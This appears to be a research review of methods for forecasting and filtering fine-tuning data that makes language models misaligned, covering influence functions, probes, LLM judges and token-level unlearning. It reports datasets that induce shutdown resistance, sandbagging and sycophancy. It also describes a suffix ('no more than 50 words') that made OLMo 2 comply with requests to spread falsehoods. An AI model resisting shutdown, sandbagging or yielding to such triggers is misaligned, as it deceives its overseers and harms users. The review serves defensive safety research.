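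They score forecasts mainly by AUROC and Brier score. AUROC is the probability that a forecaster rates the failure as more likely in a random case where it emerged than in a random case where it didn't, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better. A forecaster that always answered 22% would have an AUROC of 0.5 and a Brier score of about 0.17.

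### Asking a model directly

Frontier models did badly when Chen and colleagues simply asked them for the probability of a given failure. Each model received 100 training examples, a definition of the failure with sample questions, and a description of the target model. Their AUROCs ranged from 0.48 to 0.65, and Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest. Giving two of the stronger forecasters 200 or 350 examples made their Brier scores slightly worse.

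Results from weaker models helped much more. When three frontier models were also shown how weaker models had changed after training on the same data, their AUROCs rose from 0.57–0.64 to 0.72–0.76. Most of the gain came from the first weaker model, so one trial run that uses little compute may help more than a careful reading of the data.

Language models did better in a different test. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) took 64 datasets with known side effects and asked machine-learning researchers and language models which of eight behaviours each dataset would induce. Many datasets induced several, so a random guess was right half the time. The researchers were right in 63% of trials and GPT-5.6 Sol in 86%. But part of the model's success came from often answering "resisting shutdown", which 67% of the datasets induced. In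 57% of trials, it named the behaviour that the dataset was built to induce, compared with 21% for the researchers and 12.5% for random guessing. Larger models did not always forecast better than smaller ones.

Every dataset in this test had a side effect, so a forecaster never had to predict whether there would be one. This may be why GPT-5.6 Sol did much better here than on Chen and colleagues' benchmark, where it answered 48.8% of a balanced set of questions correctly.

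### Asking the model about its own training

Chen and colleagues asked each target model to forecast the effect of its own training, using the same prompt they gave the outside forecasters. The AUROC was 0.448, below chance, even though each model contains the parameters that training will change. The researchers caution that the target models were weaker than the frontier forecasters, so the result may reflect poor forecasting in general rather than a specific lack of self-knowledge.

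A fairer test would compare the model with an equally informed outsider. According to *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026), Felix Binder and colleagues did this in 2024 and found that a model fine-tuned to predict its own behaviour did so better than a different model fine-tuned to predict that same behaviour. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts an objection by Song and colleagues that models are better at predicting similar models, and a model is most similar to itself. In the experiments that *Can LLMs Introspect?* examined, a simple linear classifier that used only the input text did as well as the model. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* concludes that models can have privileged access to themselves on some tasks, but not reliably.

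Predicting how an update will change a model also seems harder than predicting the model's current behaviour. A model can work out what it would answer now and then describe that answer. It has no obvious way to do the same for training, because reading an example in a prompt doesn't compute the example's gradient.

In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) tested self-forecasts directly. They fine-tuned three models on 50 examples of each of 24 traits, one trait at a time, and measured how the other traits changed. The table shows how well different forecasts ranked those changes.

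| Basis of the forecast | Rank correlation with the actual changes |
|---|---|
| Other models fine-tuned on the same data | 0.71 |
| The same model, instructed to show the trait | 0.58 |
| The same model's average change after training on other traits | 0.58 |
| Claude Opus 5.5's prediction | 0.35 |
| The model's own prediction | 0.24 |

The models could partly predict how they would change, but Opus 5.5 did slightly better. This comparison doesn't settle whether the models have self-knowledge either, since Opus is more capable and received different prompts. More usefully, observing a model's behaviour under an instruction gave a much better forecast than asking the model. Its behaviour seems to contain information about how it will generalise that it can't report.

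Putting examples in the prompt was less reliable. With eight examples of a trait, the correlation was 0.67 for the base version of Qwen3.5-9B but 0.16 for the version trained as an assistant. Some changes would also be hard to guess from the training text. For instance, training on cooperative answers made all three models more willing to comply with harmful requests.

Developers could try to train a model to better forecast the effects of its own training, but it may then behave differently from the original model, whose training it was meant to forecast. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found that fine-tuning models to predict their own behaviour also changed that behaviour.

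### Combining four signals

Chen and colleagues got much better forecasts by splitting the problem into parts:

1. GPT-5 samples between 100 and 200 of a dataset's 1,000 rows and writes a short report on any harmful patterns and how common they are. It doesn't know which model or failure mode the forecast is about.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro reads the report and some of the rows, then rates from 0 to 100 how coherently the data pushes a model towards a given failure. Chen and colleagues average five readings.
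3. A logistic regression combines this rating with three other numbers. They fitted it to 2,336 results from the weaker models.

The table lists the four signals and their weights.

| Signal | Meaning | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| α | How often this failure emerged in the training results | +0.96 |
| γ | How coherently the dataset pushes towards this failure | −0.50 |
| B | The dataset's highest γ for any failure | +2.40 |
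| b | How often the target model failed this way before training | −0.19 |

Each signal counts in standard deviations from its average in the training results. If p is the forecast probability,

log(p/(1 − p)) = −1.97 + 0.96α − 0.50γ + 2.40B − 0.19b

If all four signals are average, p is 12%. Raising both γ and B by one standard deviation gives 48%, and lowering both by one gives 2%.

The method reached an AUROC of 0.801 and a Brier score of 0.134, better than any other forecaster tested. Given the same four numbers in a prompt, GPT-5.6 Sol reached an AUROC of 0.785, so it ranked the cases almost as well. But its Brier score was 0.206, worse than always answering 22%. The regression helps mainly by turning the four numbers into realistic probabilities.

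B has the largest weight because bad data tends to cause several failures at once. A dataset of flattering business advice contains little that resembles deception, so its γ for deception might be low. But its γ for sycophancy is high, which raises B, and B raises the forecast for every failure. Consistent with this, datasets with a higher B caused more kinds of failure after training, with a correlation of 0.79.

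However, the weights exaggerate the difference between B and γ. The two have a correlation of 0.97, so the regression can hardly separate them. Refitting without B gave an AUROC of 0.809 and refitting without γ gave 0.802, compared with 0.797 for all four signals fitted in the same way. Removing both lowered it to 0.736. The forecast therefore needs only one of these two measures of how corrupting the dataset is. The negative weight on γ doesn't mean that a coherent push towards a failure makes that failure less likely.

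Removing α lowered the AUROC the most, to 0.655. α alone uses no information about the dataset, yet it reached 0.713, higher than any frontier model asked directly. It works because some failures emerge much more often than others. But for any one failure, α is the same for every dataset, so it can't help a developer choose between datasets. On that task its AUROC is exactly 0.5, while the full method reaches 0.79.

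The method is much weaker at distinguishing between models. For a given dataset and failure, only b differs between models, and its effect is small. Yet up to 40% of the variation in the training results, including noise, depended on the particular combination of model and dataset. Ye and colleagues' results suggest that the least obvious effects depend more on the model. They found their datasets using a small Qwen model and then trained five other models on them. The side effect appeared in all five models 84% of the time when language models had predicted it correctly, compared with 53% when none had.

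Subliminal learning is the extreme case because it depends on a shared base model. None of the benchmark's datasets tested it, and a forecaster that relies on reading the data would probably miss it, as GPT-4o did with the Reagan data.

### Using the forecasts to filter UltraChat

Chen and colleagues then used the forecasts to clean datasets. Their program forecasts the risk of each failure and flags any whose risk is above the level expected from harmless data. A language-model classifier, prompted with the forecast and the reasons for it, reads the rows and drops those that show a flagged failure. The program repeats these steps until it flags no more failures.

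They first tried the classifier on a mixture of harmless answers, sycophantic business advice and coding help with deliberately poor effort (sandbagging). It found 2% of the sandbagging rows without the forecast and 21% with it. Part of the problem was that the original prompt described overconfidence and flattery. With a more neutral prompt and no forecast, the classifier found 9%.

The main test used 1,000 rows of UltraChat that had passed OpenAI's moderation filter for fine-tuning data. The forecast-based filter removed 244 of them. On the multiple-choice questions, it gave the lowest misalignment of the methods in the main comparison for three of four models and tied with an ordinary classifier for the fourth. For most of the models, Chen and colleagues also removed 244 rows at random as a control. The table shows how many percentage points training added to the failure rate, averaged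 over 15 failures and counting any fall as 0.

| Model | No filtering | Forecast-based filter | Random removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.05 | 0.92 | 4.08 |
| Nemotron-3 Super 120B | 1.30 | 1.04 | 1.71 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.28 | 1.17 | 0.73 |

The filter did better than random removal on two models and worse on GPT-4.1. On a fourth model, Qwen3.6-27B, every figure was at most 0.02, too small to compare.

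The differences are small, and it is unclear how many would reappear in another training run. Removing a quarter of the rows at random doubled the added misalignment on Qwen3.5-4B, which is hard to explain by the content of those rows. Chen and colleagues' error bars for these tests account for the choice of questions but not for randomness in training.

When 100 of the 1,000 rows were sycophantic business advice, the filter reduced the added misalignment by 26% on Qwen3.5-4B and 59% on Nemotron, compared with no filtering.

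The multiple-choice results did not clearly carry over to open conversation. Chen and colleagues used Petri, an auditing tool from Anthropic, in which one model talks to a target model for up to 30 turns and a judge rates how concerning the target's behaviour is from 1 to 10. They ran 1,500 audits of each version of GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 without this extra training averaged 2.82. The version trained on all of UltraChat averaged 2.95 and the version trained on the filtered data averaged 2.91, a difference that was not statistically significant. In audits of up to 10 turns, the filtered version scored slightly worse than the unfiltered one.

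### From a dataset to a row

Chen and colleagues suggest that the filter may have helped so little in conversation because the forecasts are about whole datasets, while a filter has to decide about individual rows. Neither α nor b depends on the row, and γ and B describe the whole dataset. The forecaster can therefore predict that a dataset will make a model sycophantic without scoring any row. At this stage the method is a content filter with better instructions, because the classifier judges each row by looking for visible signs of sycophancy.

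A developer could score part of a dataset by forecasting the dataset's effect with and without it. This makes more sense for large groups of rows, such as everything from one supplier, than for single rows. GPT-5 reads at most a fifth of the rows before writing its report, so it would usually miss any given row. Even if it read that row, one row in a thousand would hardly change the report, and the ratings vary from one reading to the next.

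A row's effect also depends on the rest of the dataset. One flattering answer, for example, probably does little unless many others resemble it. But the prompt instructs the classifier to predict whether training on many rows like this one would contribute to misalignment, rather than what this row will do in this dataset. The classifier might therefore drop a useful but slightly flattering answer even when the dataset has too few such answers to cause harm. It might also keep rows that look harmless individually but form a harmful pattern together.

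Chen and colleagues propose using influence estimates to extend the forecasts to individual rows. A developer could have a language model read every candidate dataset, then compute gradients only for those the model rates as dangerous. This would save a lot of computation, but the gradient step could not catch any dataset that the model wrongly cleared.

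## Tests of removing the examples predicted to cause misalignment

Chen and colleagues forecast the effect of a whole dataset and used a classifier to choose which examples to drop. Other researchers score every example, remove the ones with the highest scores and retrain. This has greatly reduced some kinds of misbehaviour and left others unchanged. In some tests, rating the examples with a language model worked better than any estimate from gradients or activations.

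### Ranking bad advice by influence

Paulo and colleagues used a main pool made up entirely of bad career advice, so they were testing whether some bad examples do more harm than others. They compared influence scores from EK-FAC with WildGuard, an open moderation model built on Mistral-7B. WildGuard labeled every example unsafe, so they ranked the examples by the probability it assigned to "unsafe". The table shows the share of misaligned answers after they removed 20% of the pool, with 12 retrained models for each row.

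| Examples removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Random | about 45% |
| Most influential | about 40% |
| Least influential | almost 55% |
| Most harmful according to WildGuard | no significant change |
| Least harmful according to WildGuard | about 47% |

The influence scores contain information that WildGuard's ratings lack. But even with the best filter, the model still gave misaligned answers 40% of the time, because the remaining 4,720 examples were also bad advice.

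Influence scores also did better than WildGuard on bad advice about cars and education. Paulo and colleagues ruled out some simpler explanations. Ranking examples by length or training loss had little or no effect, and repeating some examples to keep the number of training steps constant hardly changed the results. The scores came from answers to the same 44 questions used in the evaluation, so the filter might have worked only on those questions. However, scores from 22 of them ranked the examples about as well when tested on all 44.

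A small amount of bad advice was enough to misalign the model. Training on a random 5% of the pool (295 examples) gave a slightly higher misalignment rate than training on all of it. The most harmful selection of 5% gave a rate of 60%, and the least harmful gave about 20%. When Paulo and colleagues repeated the examples to fill a normal-length run, the most influential 1% (59 examples) reproduced most of the misalignment, while the least influential 1% produced almost none. A filter that caught 95% of the bad advice could therefore still fail to prevent misalignment, at least if the model trained only on the remaining 5%.

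The scores may partly reflect how well each example teaches the bad advice itself. Models trained on the least influential 20% of examples gave bad answers to career questions just under 80% of the time, compared with about 95% for models trained on the full pool.

In one of the most influential examples, the advice to a mobile developer who wanted to move into research was to wait for NASA's invitation to become a lead scientist. In one of the least influential, the advice to an engineer with 14 years of experience was to take a beginners' course. Influence correlated moderately with how confident and how clearly wrong an example was. A language model rated the examples on these and similar qualities, but selecting by its ratings changed misalignment less than selecting by influence. Paulo and colleagues say they have no convincing account of what makes an example influential.

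The ranking also depends on the model. Two training runs of the same model gave influence scores with a rank correlation of 0.75 to 0.85. Between different models, the correlation was mostly 0.3 to 0.6 for car advice and sometimes negative for career and educational advice. This limits how well one model's scores work for another. For example, scores from a 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model had about half the effect on the 7-billion-parameter version that the smaller model's own scores had. Scores were not clearly more similar within a model family than between families, so a developer can't assume that a smaller model from the target model's family will give good scores.

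### Pools that mix good and bad examples

Paulo and colleagues repeated the test on a pool that was half good advice and half bad. WildGuard scored a random bad example as more harmful than a random good one 99.98% of the time, compared with 91.71% for EK-FAC. They used each method to remove the 20% of the pool it scored highest. Everything removed using WildGuard was bad advice, while about 4% of what was removed using EK-FAC was good. Yet the models trained on the data left after EK-FAC filtering were slightly less misaligned, even though that data contained slightly more bad advice.

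Kowal and colleagues tested Concept Influence on four datasets, each with half its answers flawed. The flaws were biased opinions, insecure code, bad medical advice and mistakes on school maths problems from GSM8K. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on each dataset, removed the examples with the highest scores, retrained, and had a language model rate how evil or sycophantic the models' answers were. They compared Concept Influence with ordinary influence functions, the projection difference and the vector filter, but not with a content judge.

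On Qwen, removing the examples chosen by Concept Influence reduced evil the most on all four datasets. Training on only the 10–20% of examples with the highest scores often produced a more evil model than training on everything. With insecure code, the evil score rose from about 1 to about 10 out of 100. Part of this increase is expected, because a subset chosen for harm contains a larger share of flawed examples than the full dataset, which is half flawed. Training on examples picked by a content judge that found all the flawed ones could also have raised the score.

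The cheaper methods worked well when the flawed data resembled the test questions, as with medical advice and opinions. They had trouble with the maths mistakes, where the vector filter sometimes failed entirely to find the harmful examples. In one problem, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May. The flawed answer doubles 48 instead of halving it and gets a total of 144 instead of 72. Nothing in this answer is evil, so its activation along the "evil" direction poorly predicts what the model will learn from it. The projection difference did better on the maths mistakes, probably because it subtracts the activation of the model's own answer.

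The ranking of methods varied by trait. For sycophancy in Qwen, the projection difference did best on opinions and medical advice. Kowal and colleagues suggest that this is because Qwen was already somewhat sycophantic, so the difference between a training answer and what the model would have written mattered more. On Llama, ordinary influence functions did worse than the methods that use a trait direction.

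### A few unsafe answers among thousands

A developer is more likely to face a few bad examples in a large dataset than a pool that is half bad. Pan, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution*, hid small numbers of unsafe answers among 41,573 ordinary conversations. In one version they added 97 unsafe answers and 127 safe replies, such as refusals, to unsafe prompts. A good filter should remove the unsafe answers and keep the safe replies, even though the prompts are similar.

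Their method, DABUF, compares each example's gradient with the gradient of some unsafe target text, as LESS does. They found that a model's own unsafe answers made poor targets when the answers were long, because most of the words were harmless and added noise. They therefore used a content filter to find better ones:

1. Llama Guard, Meta's moderation model, screens the whole dataset and picks out fewer than 200 suspicious examples.
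2. People read these and discard the false alarms.
3. The confirmed unsafe examples become the target, and DABUF ranks the whole dataset by how closely each gradient matches theirs.

For short answers that showed gender bias, DABUF could use the model's answers directly. It detected unsafe examples better than the best existing methods, by up to 7.5% on the hidden unsafe answers and 44.1% on gender bias. Models retrained on the filtered data were also safer. However, the safety tests for the hidden answers used only 20 or 30 prompts, so one changed answer moves the result by 3 to 5 percentage points. The later version of the paper, *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution with Denoised Representation*, addresses the noise directly by giving neutral words less weight in both the target and the training examples.

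Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *DATE-LM*, ran a broader comparison with fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 ordinary ones. They measured detection by the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 1 if every unsafe example ranks above every safe one and would be below 0.01 for a random ranking. They then repeated the test with safe replies to unsafe prompts mixed in.

| Method | Without safe replies to unsafe prompts | With them |
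|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 0.827 | 0.817 |
| Llama Guard | 0.782 | 0.766 |
| Similarity of activations, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.989 | 0.585 |
| LESS, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.627 | 0.372 |
| EK-FAC, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.609 | 0.334 |

The moderation models' results barely changed, but the other methods flagged many of the safe replies as unsafe. This is a serious fault in a forecast of what an example teaches, because training on a refusal should make an unsafe answer less likely. The target text contained only unsafe examples, so an example could score high just by sharing their subject and style. A target that contrasts unsafe answers with safe ones might avoid this.

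Detection scores don't fully determine how safe the retrained model will be. When Jiao and colleagues removed the 30 examples that each method ranked as most unsafe and retrained the model, safety improved more with LESS.

### A side effect of real preference data

The researchers built the harmful mixture themselves in all of these tests except the OpenAssistant experiments. In Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri studied a fault in a released model, OLMo 2 7B. Its developers had trained it with direct preference optimisation (DPO) after supervised fine-tuning. Each DPO example has a prompt, an accepted answer and a rejected one, and training makes the accepted answer more likely relative to the rejected one.

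Before DPO, the model refused a request to spread false information about a competitor. Afterwards it still refused, unless the request ended with an instruction such as "no more than 50 words". It then complied 95% of the time. Xiao and Aranguri traced this behaviour to the preference data as follows:

1. They found 150 prompts on which the model refused before DPO and complied afterwards.
2. For each prompt, they ran both answers through the model as it was before DPO and subtracted the refusal's average activations from those of the harmful answer. They averaged the results into a single direction, the probe.
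3. For each of the 378,000 preference pairs, they subtracted the rejected answer's activations from the accepted answer's.
4. They ranked the pairs by cosine similarity to the probe.

The probe takes little computation, but building it requires answers from a model that has already become misaligned. In the top-ranked pairs, the accepted answer complied with an offensive request and the rejected answer refused.

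Removing the 30,000 pairs the probe ranked highest, about 8% of the data, and repeating DPO cut harmful answers to 120 other prompts by 63%. When this many pairs were removed, the probe did better than a version of LESS and a language model that rated how much more toxic the accepted answer was than the rejected one. Both of these methods did better than the probe at the smallest number of pairs removed. Once built, the probe cost about $30 to run on the full dataset, compared with about $320 for LESS and $500 for the language model.

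Swapping the accepted and rejected answers in those 30,000 pairs cut harmful answers by 78%, which suggests that many of the pairs were labeled the wrong way round. Swapping a pair also trains the model against the behavior that the pair would have reinforced, which removing it does not do.

The largest reduction, 84%, came from identifying four of the 20 language models that had written the answers and dropping every pair with an answer from any of them. This filter was less selective, and would have removed about 37% of the pairs if all 20 models had contributed equally. Each way of ranking the data picked a different set of four models, so it is not clear that those four were the main cause.

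This kind of side effect may be common. Goodfire's *predictive data debugging* reports that training on Dolci, a newer collection of about 260,000 preference pairs, improved general performance but made models less robust to certain harmful requests.

### Ordinary behaviours in OLMo 3

Rosser and Lee (2026) tested whether the same sort of filtering could remove habits that a chatbot picks up in ordinary fine-tuning. They first checked their methods by planting 6,000 examples of risky financial advice among 6,000 ordinary conversations. A model trained on this mix gave misaligned answers 18.72% of the time. For each method, they then removed the 6,000 highest-scoring examples and retrained the model.

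| Method | Financial examples removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| Random removal | 50.3% | 13.94% |
| EK-FAC | 70.8% | 12.15% |
| Change in activations during training | 67.6% | 6.14% |
| Probe | 76.4% | 2.65% |
| Language-model judge | 97.3% | 0% |

The probe was a direction in the activations that separated answers written to show the behaviour from those written to avoid it. The judge, Gemini 3 Flash, rated each example from −5 to 5.

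EK-FAC did only slightly better than random removal. Each model answered eight questions 100 times, so random variation in the answers alone could explain the difference. EK-FAC also removed more of the financial advice than the method based on changes in activations, but left twice as much misalignment. Paulo and colleagues, by contrast, had found EK-FAC worse at detecting bad advice but slightly better at reducing misalignment. Different targets may explain some of the disagreement. Paulo and colleagues contrasted misaligned answers with better answers to the same question, while Rosser and Lee describe their target only as a set of queries.

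For the main experiment, they fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on about 25,000 examples from the dataset its developers had used to turn it into a chatbot. They looked at seven behaviours that increased after fine-tuning:

- using bold text and other formatting
- giving both sides of an argument
- mentioning ethical frameworks such as utilitarianism
- leaning towards liberal views
- leaning towards the Chinese government's views
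- telling users that their feelings are valid
- refusing harmful requests and suggesting something else

For each behaviour, the researchers removed the 10% or 25% of examples that each method ranked highest, then retrained the model. Except for refusal, no method reliably reduced the behaviour more than random removal did. Only about 0.2% of the examples contained a phrase like "your feelings are valid", yet removing 10% of the data did not make the model use such phrases less often. Removing the examples the probe ranked highest seemed to reduce mentions of ethical frameworks, but the resulting model was a poor chatbot in general and scored low on the other behaviours too.

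Rosser and Lee also deleted the markers for bold text from every training example, but the share of answers with bold text did not fall. When they trained a model on coding problems alone, it still gave both sides of arguments and leaned liberal, though it used less bold text and validated users' feelings less than a model trained on the full sample.

The model trained only on code did not become more likely to refuse harmful requests. When Rosser and Lee added back the examples that the judge or probe had ranked highest for refusal, refusals returned. This result supports the idea that a limited set of examples teaches refusal. It also fits the OLMo 2 results, where removing 8% of the preference pairs restored many lost refusals.

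### Taught or merely elicited

Rosser and Lee offer two explanations for the behaviours they could not remove. One is that each example in the dataset teaches the behaviour a little, so no small group is responsible. The other is that the model could already behave this way before fine-tuning, and learning to act as an assistant brings the behaviour out. In that case, coding problems can make a model lean liberal because they teach it to act like a chatbot, and the chatbot character it already knows leans liberal.

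Both explanations predict that targeted removal will work no better than random removal, so distinguishing them requires a different kind of test. Rosser and Lee cut off the published chatbot's answers just before a behaviour appeared and had the model from before fine-tuning continue them. For most of the behaviours, it continued in much the same way as the chatbot. Starting the earlier model's reasoning with "Okay," also made it behave more like the fine-tuned model. These results favour the second explanation, as does the fact that the developers had already trained the model on 100 billion tokens that included instructions and worked reasoning before fine-tuning it.

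If the behaviours came from earlier training, filtering should work better on a model that hadn't had that training. Rosser and Lee started from the version before those 100 billion tokens and trained it for four times as long. Filtering then worked somewhat better for two of the behaviours, especially validating feelings. But models that showed less of a behaviour were often worse assistants too, so filtering may have reduced the behaviours partly by making the models worse at answering questions at all.

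Validating feelings doesn't fit clearly into either category. The model from before fine-tuning did not continue the cut-off answers this way, so fine-tuning apparently taught the behaviour. But filtering could not remove it from the main model. This might be because many examples with a sympathetic tone teach it without using the phrase.

A behaviour that fine-tuning only elicits can also be easy to filter out, provided the rest of the data wouldn't elicit it anyway. Emergent misalignment may well be such a behaviour, since 59 repeated pieces of bad advice could produce most of it and other studies link it to personas that the model has already learned. Removing the financial advice eliminated it because ordinary conversations didn't bring it out.

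Rosser and Lee used 1% of the full dataset and trained only rank-64 adapters, so their model was a much weaker chatbot than the published one. It gave usable answers to 49% of the test questions, compared with 98% for the published model. A longer run, or one that tuned every parameter, might teach behaviours that this short run only elicited. Retraining was also slow and expensive, so they tried a longer series of removals for only one behaviour and one method, using the judge to remove examples that gave both sides of an argument. As they removed more data, the behaviour fell just as much with random removal as with the judge.

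### When a forecast beats a content judge

The number of examples removed may explain why WildGuard did slightly worse than EK-FAC on a pool of advice that was half bad, while the judge did far better than EK-FAC on the financial data. Paulo and colleagues removed 20% of the advice pool, so even a perfect detector would have left 60% of the bad advice in place. It therefore mattered which bad examples were removed first, and influence scores can help choose them. Rosser and Lee removed exactly as many examples as there were bad ones, so a judge that recognised nearly all the bad examples could remove them without ranking them by harm.

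A judge therefore seems the better choice if a developer can recognise the bad examples and do without all of them. A judge also needs no trial run, and its ratings give a more natural cut-off than a ranking by gradient similarity. Influence scores are more useful when there are too many bad examples to drop, or when nearly everything in the pool has the same flaw.

The results also depend on the quality of the judge, since an influence method that beats a moderation model may not beat a stronger language model with a better prompt. WildGuard's probabilities were not designed to rank pieces of bad advice, and Paulo and colleagues say that a better harmfulness baseline may exist. The judge in the OLMo 2 test rated only toxicity, although adding a rating for how well the answer followed instructions didn't improve the results. Rosser and Lee told their judge to ignore an example's topic and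 look for habits that could indirectly encourage the behaviour, so it was partly forecasting the example's effect, though by reading the text.

A judge can't detect harm that is invisible in the text, as with subliminal learning. Less extreme cases may occur in ordinary data. *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (2025) reports that fine-tuning datasets often contain examples that weaken a model's safety training without looking harmful. Its method finds them from activations in the layers most sensitive to safety, and removing these examples reduced the damage. Forecasts have their clearest advantage over a judge on data like this, but most retraining tests comparing the two used examples whose flaws a careful reader could see.

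## The cost to capability

Removing training examples also removes whatever is useful in them. In most of the tests described so far, researchers measured how far misbehaviour fell and checked little else. How much capability a model loses depends partly on the data and partly on the method, since a developer can sometimes keep an example and still stop the model from learning a bad lesson from it.

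### When a filter can separate good lessons from bad

In the one-step example with two parameters, A only raises misbehaviour, B only lowers the capability loss, and C does both. The table shows the results a developer can get from this pool.

| Treatment of the pool | Rise in misbehaviour | Fall in capability loss |
|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Drop A | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Drop A and C | 0 | 0.2 |
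| Drop A and edit C's gradient | 0 | 0.4 |

A filter can separate useful effects from harmful ones only if some examples, like A, push the model towards misbehaviour but contribute little to the useful update. If every example in the pool is like C, dropping a tenth of them removes a tenth of the benefit along with a tenth of the harm, however the filter ranks them. The model may lose less of the benefit if many other examples teach the same skill, because it can then learn that skill without C.

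The last row of the table keeps C but removes the part of its gradient that affects misbehaviour. If g is the example's gradient and m is the gradient of misbehaviour,

edited gradient = g − [(g · m) / (m · m)] m

For C this gives (−1, 2) + (1, 0) = (0, 2). The training step now moves only the second parameter, so it keeps the whole capability gain and leaves misbehaviour unchanged.

This works so well only because skill and misbehaviour depend on different parameters here. If the gradient of the capability loss were (−0.6, 0.8), raising the first parameter would increase both skill and misbehaviour. C would then lower the capability loss by 0.22, and the edited version by 0.16. If the gradient were (−1, 0), anything that improved the skill would also increase misbehaviour, and the edit would remove the whole benefit.

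Later training can also undo the edit. C's edited gradient is the same as B's. In the influence-function example, B raised misbehaviour by 2 once training had settled, because the rest of the data pushed the first parameter up in response. A developer could prevent this by editing the gradient at every step, which would hold the first parameter fixed, but B would then lower the capability loss by 2 instead of 4. Gradient routing, covered in the next section, instead directs unwanted learning into parameters that the developer can later remove.

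### False alarms in a mostly harmless pool

Even if the bad examples teach nothing useful, a filter can drop many good ones by mistake. In the OLMo 3 test with planted financial advice, the probe caught 76.4% of the bad examples and the language-model judge caught 97.3%. Half of the pool was bad and each method removed exactly half, so each method dropped one good example for every bad one it missed. The probe therefore dropped 23.6% of the good examples, and the judge dropped 2.7%.

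Suppose a developer applies filters with these rates to a million examples, of which 1% are bad.

| | Probe | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Bad examples dropped, out of 10,000 | 7,640 | 9,730 |
| Good examples dropped, out of 990,000 | 233,640 | 26,730 |
| Share of dropped examples that are bad | 3% | 27% |

The probe would drop about 31 good examples for every bad one, and even the judge would drop almost three.

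In practice, the developer would set the filter's threshold to suit this pool. To catch 8,000 of the bad examples and have at least half of the dropped examples be bad, the developer must keep the false-alarm rate at or below 0.8%. Whether a method can do this depends on how much the scores of good and bad examples overlap at the extremes, and a test on a pool that is half bad hardly measures that overlap.

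Losing a quarter of the good data might do little damage if the losses were random, but the good examples a filter wrongly drops tend to resemble the bad ones. Several methods in the earlier tests mistook safe replies to unsafe prompts for unsafe answers, and a filter based on activations might drop stories about villains. Suppose 2,000 good examples explain the risks of an investment, and the filter drops 90% of them. Those 2,000 make up only 0.2% of the pool, so a test that averages over many subjects would barely register the loss, even though the model would miss most of its training on that subject.

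### Reaching full capability with 5% of the data

Kowal and colleagues measured both harm and capability on OpenAssistant, a collection of over 10,000 branching conversations written by people, about 2–3% of which is toxic. They fine-tuned the base version of Qwen2-7B on the English conversations, avoiding the newer Qwen2.5 because it already followed instructions well. They then ranked the examples by each method's forecast of how evil they would make the model, and trained new models on only those ranked safest.

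The best result came from the vector filter, which scores an example by its average activation along the "evil" direction.

| Training data | Capability score | Evil score, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38 | 0.5 |
| All | 67 | 2.3 |
| Safest 5% | 67 | 0.8 |

Training on the safest 5% of the data produced the full measured gain in capability with only a sixth of the increase in evil. The method that selected this data used the least compute of those compared.

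It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from choosing the right examples. Training on all the data takes 20 times as many steps as training on 5% of it, and taking fewer steps may alone cause less harm. In tests of SEAL, a random fifth of the data made one model about as safe as a selected fifth. The fairest comparison is therefore with a model trained on a random 5% of OpenAssistant. The evil scores were also low throughout, so there was little harm for the filter to remove.

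The capability score comes from a benchmark that uses conversations with several turns to test whether a model follows complex instructions and keeps track of what the user said earlier. The base model already had most of its knowledge and language ability, so a few hundred or thousand good conversations might be enough to teach it to act as an assistant. The benchmark doesn't test whether the other 95% of the data would have taught the model anything about rare subjects, programming or mathematics. It also doesn't measure whether the filtered model refuses harmless requests about crime or violence, which is a likely side effect of training on only the least "evil" conversations. To find such problems, a developer would have to test the model on the subjects and kinds of request that the filter dropped most often.

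### Changing part of an example

Some methods keep the example but change what the model learns from it. They can harm capability less than deletion does, and they can also be more effective, because deleting influential examples sometimes achieves little. In *IF-Guide*, Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) first tried deletion on Pythia-160M, a small language model trained on a billion tokens of web text. Removing up to 10% of the training examples, starting with those that most influenced toxic answers, lowered toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half lowered it by 33%, but the model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts text, rose by 21%, and its accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage fell by 13%.

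A long document can contain a few toxic sentences and a lot of harmless text, so their own method works on single tokens:

1. Compute each token's influence on toxic completions and subtract its influence on harmless ones. This stops common words and punctuation from scoring high.
2. Mark the 1% of tokens with the highest scores, and rank the documents by how many marked tokens they contain and how high those tokens score.
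3. Work down the ranking, selecting the marked tokens and their immediate neighbours, until the selection reaches 2% of all tokens.
4. Train on the whole corpus, but reverse the sign of the loss on the selected tokens.

Reversing the sign gives those tokens a weight of −1, so the model learns to make them less likely while still learning from the rest of the document. The table compares this with a content filter that replaced toxic documents with clean text. The toxicity figures are the share of prompts for which at least one of 25 completions was toxic.

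| Model | Training | Toxicity | Perplexity | Last-word accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | Ordinary | 56.0% | 25.8 | 45.0% |
| Pythia-160M | Content filter | 30.4% | 25.6 | 44.0% |
| Pythia-160M | IF-Guide | 5.4% | 26.8 | 43.3% |
| Pythia-1B | Ordinary | 59.1% | 18.7 | 50.9% |
| Pythia-1B | Content filter | 35.7% | 18.6 | 49.1% |
| Pythia-1B | IF-Guide | 6.5% | 22.2 | 46.4% |

IF-Guide lowered toxicity far more than the content filter, even though the filter used the same classifier that graded the completions. But it raised the larger model's perplexity by almost a fifth and lowered its accuracy by 4.5 points. Coalson and colleagues think the larger models lost more capability because the training set was too small for them. Applying the method to models that had already finished their initial training reduced capability much less. Toxicity fell by a factor of 4 to 11, while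 perplexity rose by at most 6.5% and accuracy fell by at most 1.4%.

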